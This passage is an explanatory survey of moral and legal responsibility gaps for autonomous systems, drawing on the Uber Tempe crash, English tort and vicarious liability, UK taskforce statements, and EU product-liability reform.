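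The argument is valid, but it doesn't refute Burton and colleagues. They never say that blame is fitting in these cases, only that the normal conditions for it are missing. The harder question for them is why that matters if the harm really was an accident. Part of their answer is that the public probably won't trust autonomous systems without knowing whom to hold responsible, but they offer no evidence for this empirical claim.

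Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see the real fault as a "control gap". A machine has one if its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means it exposes people to unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent this. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because people may forgive human weaknesses that a machine needn't have. Focusing on control is useful because engineers can reduce a risk before anyone gets hurt. But it again raises the question of how much risk is acceptable, which reflective equilibrium was partly meant to answer.

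### Foreseeing this accident or this kind of accident

Much of the dispute is about what a person must have foreseen and controlled to be responsible for harm. A Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), argues that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough to make someone responsible. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure and didn't know it was coming, but is responsible because they knew one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. Likewise, people who use a driverless car know that it could hit a cyclist, even if they can't say when or where.

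The example shows that blame doesn't require control over the particular event, but it is less convincing as a guide to driverless cars, because driving with a known risk of seizures is unusually dangerous. Careful drivers also know that driving can kill, so if knowingly taking a risk were enough for blame, they would be to blame for any accident they had. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober driver who crashes, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, and consider her blameless. Someone who uses a driverless car that is safer than a good human driver seems more like her than like the driver with epilepsy.

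Having foreseen the kind of accident is probably enough for someone to deserve blame, but only if the risk was unreasonable. This leaves some harms for which nobody deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also allows for a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but argues that this need not be a moral disaster. Programmers can fix the system to prevent a repetition, and a funeral can honour a victim even when nobody is to blame.

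### Responsibility without blame

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and look for another kind of responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but shrugging and walking away would be appalling. The parents are entitled to an explanation and to hear that the driver took care.

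Many people are in this position with an autonomous vehicle. In one of Kiener's examples, a car crashes because Carol's software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up, and because Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, along with any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed. He therefore disagrees with those who see a responsibility gap, and argues that there is an abundance of responsible people.

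Goetze reaches a similar conclusion by comparing developers with parents. If a child pours gravy over a cousin, the parents should apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it. Developers choose the training data, set the goals and decide when the training has succeeded, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. Goetze calls this "moral entanglement" and argues that it obliges them to apologise, explain and put things right.

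Neither view contradicts Burton and colleagues, who are writing about blame. Both views may even give victims more of what they want, which is often an explanation. But answering could become a formality if, for example, fifty people each owe a victim's family an account and each sends only a short letter.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes bear the heavy burden of making choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Delegating such a choice to a machine could lighten that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result. Reflective equilibrium has the opposite effect, because designers who use it have to face tragic choices in advance and write down their decisions.

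### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

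The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself.

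The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

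In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Nobody at Uber intended the Tempe crash or foresaw it specifically. But people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and a careful company would have planned for that. By the standard that Burton and colleagues set, Uber's failure to do so was negligent ignorance, so the crash isn't an example of a responsibility gap. It also fits the control gap well, since the car exposed people to more risk than it should have.

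Suppose instead that Uber had trained the system on such pedestrians, kept two people in the car and left the emergency braking on, but a freak reflection had still hidden Herzberg from the sensors. The theories disagree about this case. Burton and colleagues could say that nobody met the conditions for blame, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably call it a blameless accident. Kiener would still want the engineers to answer to Herzberg's family. The reasoning in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* would make whoever chose to test on public roads a candidate for punishment.

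There was plenty of blame to assign in the real case, and the problem was how people divided it. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* reviews early crashes, including this one, and finds a mismatch between the responsibility placed on humans and their ability to do their assigned job. Ordinary people may make this worse by the way they assign blame. In an experiment on partly automated cars, participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid them, according to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*.

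### Who is responsible for what

The York researchers have since moved towards more specific questions. In her thesis, Porter asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for a harm that nobody foresaw. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, which she wrote with Morgan, McDermid, Habli and others in 2023, starts from the formula "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and distinguishes four senses of "responsible": having a duty that comes with a role, having caused something, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

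The distinctions help in the Tempe case, one of the paper's examples. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and her failure to do so was one cause of the death. Uber had a duty to supervise her and to assess the risks of its software. Saying "the safety driver was responsible" may be true of her role but still misleading about who deserves most of the blame.

*What's my role?* (2024), by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, turns this into diagrams of who has which duties. The team applied them retrospectively to the Tempe crash and in advance to a program that predicts complications of diabetes. Using them in advance seems more valuable, because a company can notice that nobody is responsible for checking a certain hazard and assign someone to do it. But a diagram can't show whether that person has the time, information and authority to do the job.

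*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), by Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov, cites *Mind the Gaps* and treats the gap as a problem in logic. It counts people as responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it. In a group decision, it may be that nobody could have done so alone. But someone may have been able to prevent the situation in which nobody was responsible, and that person has second-order responsibility. A manager at Uber, for instance, might not have been able to stop the car that night, but could have given someone the authority to halt the tests. The same step can be repeated to define third-order responsibility and so on, and Jiang and Naumov show that checking whether the gap has closed becomes computationally harder as the number of steps grows. Higher-order responsibility concerns only the power to prevent harm, so it doesn't settle what the manager should have known.

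## Who compensates the victim

A court can award compensation without settling who deserves moral blame. In England it usually does so through tort law, most often the tort of negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. This standard can differ a lot from a moral one. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, points out that a learner driver has to drive as well as an experienced, careful driver, and is negligent in law if they can't.

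Burton and colleagues explain the liability gap using an employee, A, who negligently injures B while working for C. Suppose A is a courier who cycles through a red light and knocks B down. B can sue A, who may have little money. B can also sue C, because English law makes employers pay for torts their employees commit in close connection with their work. This vicarious liability applies even if C did nothing wrong.

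Now suppose C replaces A with a delivery robot, which crosses on red and knocks B down in the same way. Because the robot is property, it has no legal duties and can't commit a tort. Without a tort, C can't be vicariously liable, so B loses the easiest claim for the same injury.

### The claims that remain

B could argue that C was itself careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot. This might work if C had ignored a safety update. But a company that follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault, and a delivery firm is unlikely to find a flaw that the neural network's developers missed.

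B could also sue the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. But the Act covers "products", which probably include software only if it comes in a physical form. The robot would count, but an update sent over the internet might not. B must also prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is hard if it met official standards or if everyone knows that such robots make mistakes.

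The manufacturer has two useful defences. It isn't liable for a defect that arose after it supplied the product, which may include behaviour the robot learned in use. It also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts interpret this state-of-the-art defence narrowly, but Morgan thinks it could still defeat many claims about machine learning, where some defects may be discovered only after an accident.

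A negligence claim against the manufacturer avoids the argument about what counts as a product, but B then has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Even a known risk may be acceptable in law if the product is useful and as safe as the manufacturer can make it at reasonable cost.

All these claims are also expensive. Courts treat a driver's fault largely as a matter of common sense and rarely need expert witnesses, but a claim about a robot's software could require several. If B's claim is for a broken wrist, the experts could cost more than B would receive in compensation. Victims of ordinary road accidents can already sue car manufacturers over faulty designs or brakes, but Morgan observes that they almost never do, because suing the driver is much simpler.

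### Tech neutrality

The gap also gives employers a reason to choose machines that are more dangerous than people. In this invented example, the employer pays for all the harm an employee causes, and victims have no other claims:

| Cost per job | Employee | Machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doing the job | £300 | £330 |
| Expected harm to others | £100 | £150 |
| Employer's cost if not liable for the machine | £400 | £330 |
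| Employer's cost if liable for the machine | £400 | £480 |

An employer that isn't liable for the machine saves £70 a job by using it, although the machine costs more to run and causes more harm than the employee. Victims bear the £150 of harm. If the employer is liable, it keeps the employee. If the machine caused only £60 of harm, its full cost would be £390, and even a liable employer would switch to it.

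Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that is as risky to others as the alternative. They therefore propose statutory vicarious liability, under which a court would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user liable. They reject full legal personhood because the machine could then own property, bring lawsuits and have other rights. Personhood would also do little for the victim unless the machine had money or insurance.

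They argue that strengthening claims against manufacturers wouldn't be enough, because the user would still escape liability by replacing staff. An economist might object that a manufacturer that had to pay the £150 could pass it on by charging £480 a job, and the employer would again keep the employee. But this works only if victims' claims against manufacturers usually succeed and prices reflect how each customer uses the machine. Otherwise, a company that sends its robots out in heavy snow might pay the same as one that keeps them in.

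As a softer measure, Burton and colleagues suggest an industry code of practice that could include rules on compensating victims. If a company broke the code, its auditors could qualify its annual report. This would be quicker than passing a statute and could work across borders, but it would do less for the victims of companies that don't sign up.

### Judging a machine's conduct

Vicarious liability requires a tort, so the statute would need a way to decide when a machine's behaviour counts as one. Burton and colleagues say little about this. Making the user pay for every injury would be simpler, but it would go beyond an employer's liability for staff, which does not cover harm they cause without committing a tort.

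Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes that courts compare a machine's behaviour with that of a reasonable person and ignore its inner workings. A driverless car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. Huberman admits that treating the machine as an actor is a legal fiction, but tort law already judges outward conduct more than states of mind, as it does with learner drivers. He calls such machines legal agents without legal personhood.

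This works well for driving, where everyone knows roughly what a competent driver does, but it is harder to apply to medicine. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support a doctor's decision. For about a third of its patient states, the AI Clinician recommends treatment that doctors rarely gave, so a court might treat an unusual dose as negligent even if it would save more lives on average.

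An expert group set up by the European Commission made a similar proposal in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It wanted a company's liability for an autonomous machine to match its liability for a human doing the same job. For example, the group thought a hospital should compensate a patient harmed by a malfunction in its surgical robot, even if the hospital had taken every precaution and nobody could have foreseen the malfunction.

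The group discussed how to judge the robot's performance but reached no final conclusion. It leaned towards judging the robot against human performance until machines are better than people at avoiding harm, and after that against comparable machines on the market. A cut twice as long as a human surgeon's would clearly be a fault. If the cut was shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the question would be whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

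The higher standard would encourage hospitals to replace old robots, but it is hard to reconcile with tech neutrality. A hospital could be liable for a robot's cut that would have been acceptable from a surgeon, which gives the hospital a reason to keep using surgeons. The group softens the standard by considering which machine the hospital could reasonably have been expected to use, but that brings back much of the argument about the hospital's own care that vicarious liability was meant to avoid.

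### Complexity or legal status

Burton and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the machine's complexity and partly to its legal status, but its legal status seems the more basic cause. If a department store's lift attendant carelessly closes the gate on a customer's hand, the store is vicariously liable. If the store replaces the attendant with an automatic lift and the door does the same thing, the store isn't vicariously liable, even though the lift is simple and predictable.

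Complexity weakens the other claims. A customer injured by a lift can usually find out which part failed and who should have serviced it, but someone injured by a neural network may never learn why it acted as it did.

The distinction affects how Parliament should write the statute. If the statute covered every machine that does a job people used to do, it would include the lift, and Burton and colleagues warn against giving victims new claims that don't exist for other technologies. If it covered only "autonomous" systems, lawyers would argue about which machines qualify. Huberman limits his theory to physical machines whose behaviour isn't entirely pre-programmed. This excludes the lift, but apparently also the AI Clinician, which has no physical form.

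Morgan's *Tort Law and AI* (2024) limits statutory vicarious liability to commercial settings. This makes sense if the aim is to preserve a liability that employers used to have, because parents who buy a robot dog haven't replaced an employee and so haven't escaped any liability. But a child injured by the dog would still have to rely on the older claims. Morgan now divides the underlying principle, which he calls tech-impartiality, into two parts: the law shouldn't favour either of two equally risky technologies, and new technology shouldn't erode victims' rights.

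### What existing English law can do

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, is more optimistic about existing law. Its legal statement of July 2026 concludes that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but courts will probably take it seriously. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Burton and colleagues, by contrast, stress that autonomy makes claims against developers harder to prove.

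The two sides agree about vicarious liability itself. The taskforce accepts that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a person, though an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses one. But the final statement adds an alternative that the consultation draft didn't discuss, the "non-delegable" duty, under which someone who hands over the work remains responsible for it. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, for example, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks that whoever owes the duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if they weren't negligent in allowing its use.

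This could close much of the gap in hospitals. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains. It would help pedestrian B much less, since a delivery company doesn't normally owe strangers in the street this kind of duty.

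Even in hospitals, the position is unclear when everyone was careful. A non-delegable duty is usually a duty to ensure that somebody takes reasonable care, so a trust may not have breached it if the developer, the trust and the doctor all took reasonable care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects that if a doctor reasonably relied on wrong advice, the defence will argue that the claim fails because nobody breached a duty. The patient might then have to seek compensation from the developer. Burton and colleagues found a gap for advisory systems in this same situation, and their proposed statute would settle the position more clearly.

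The taskforce is more persuasive about causation, which it thinks is no harder to prove in AI cases than in other difficult cases. Experts could rerun a system with different inputs to find out what caused a bad result. Where several breaches of duty combined to cause an injury, a claimant may only need to show that the defendant's breach made a material contribution.

Product liability law still has a gap around software that the courts may not be able to close. Clyde & Co says that X-ray equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, but a chatbot that a doctor consults probably wouldn't. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review whether the definition of a product should include software.

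### Making the insurer pay

Parliament chose a more direct solution for driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate the victim of an accident caused by an insured car that was driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. If the car has no insurance, the owner pays. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's liability but provides for a formal authorisation process to replace the government's list of qualifying cars.

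The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. Morgan sees an advantage in this, because insurers have more money and expertise than most victims, can spot a pattern of accidents in one model, and can charge more to insure it. But insurers face the same difficulties over defects and software as B would, so in practice they may bear much of the loss. The Act applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car, which in Morgan's view excludes Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over.

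Morgan objects that the Act breaches tech-impartiality, this time to the disadvantage of machines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a taxi driver and a driverless taxi each cause £150 of expected harm per shift, including £50 that no careful driver could have avoided. The company or its insurer pays £100 for the driver's negligence but the full £150 for the driverless taxi. If the driver otherwise costs £300 per shift and the driverless taxi £270, the company's total bill is £400 with the driver and £420 with the driverless taxi, so it keeps the driver. But when all the harm is counted, the driver costs £450 and the driverless taxi £420.

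One solution would be to judge driverless cars by the standard of a reasonable driver, but some victims would then lose their claims. Morgan suggests considering strict liability for human drivers as well, which would protect more people and remove arguments about whether the car was driving itself. It would also make ordinary driving more expensive, so it may be hard to win support for.

### Europe's stronger product claims

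The European Union has concentrated on manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and manufacturers will remain liable for defects that arise from later updates within their control. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

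These changes deal with several, but not all, of the obstacles that Burton and colleagues identified. The state-of-the-art defence remains available unless a member state removes it, although the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had recommended against allowing it for digital technology. The directive also doesn't make a business liable merely for using a machine in place of an employee. Morgan, writing while the revision was still a proposal, said it wouldn't address the liability gap. The directive also won't change the UK's 1987 Act.

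The expert group had wanted to go further. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that poses an increased risk to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It also considered a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian for reasons nobody can establish. The robot might have been defective, the retailer might have missed an update or overloaded it, or teenagers might have jumped on it. If the causes within the retailer's control were much more likely than the others, the group thought the retailer should have to disprove them. It also thought that if a company failed to record or share essential data, courts should presume the data would have helped the victim.

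The Commission later proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but has since withdrawn it, as reported in SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A victim who wants to sue the user of an AI system rather than its manufacturer therefore still depends mainly on national law.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

With an advisory system, the victim can still sue a human. However, Tom Lawton, the doctor who co-wrote *Mind the Gaps*, and his colleagues have argued that clinicians may become "liability sinks", taking the blame for the system's errors. A patient can bring a familiar negligence claim against the doctor who gave the wrong dose, whereas a claim against the developer would involve arguing about software and defects.

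According to the taskforce's statement, a doctor might be negligent for failing to check a system's advice, or for using the system without understanding it well enough. A radiologist might also be negligent for not using a system that is good at finding tumours. Clyde & Co advises that clinicians who use chatbots should record why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. These records may help in court, but keeping them adds work for doctors when the system was supposed to save them time.

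An NHS doctor won't usually pay the damages personally, because the trust is vicariously liable, but a finding of negligence can still harm the doctor's career. Morgan raises a similar concern about people who supervise automated cars. He thinks holding a learner to an experienced driver's standard is much less objectionable than blaming a supervisor for reacting too slowly when no human could have reacted in time. Statutory vicarious liability could ease this pressure on doctors, because a patient could claim against the hospital for the system's bad advice without proving that the doctor was careless to follow it.
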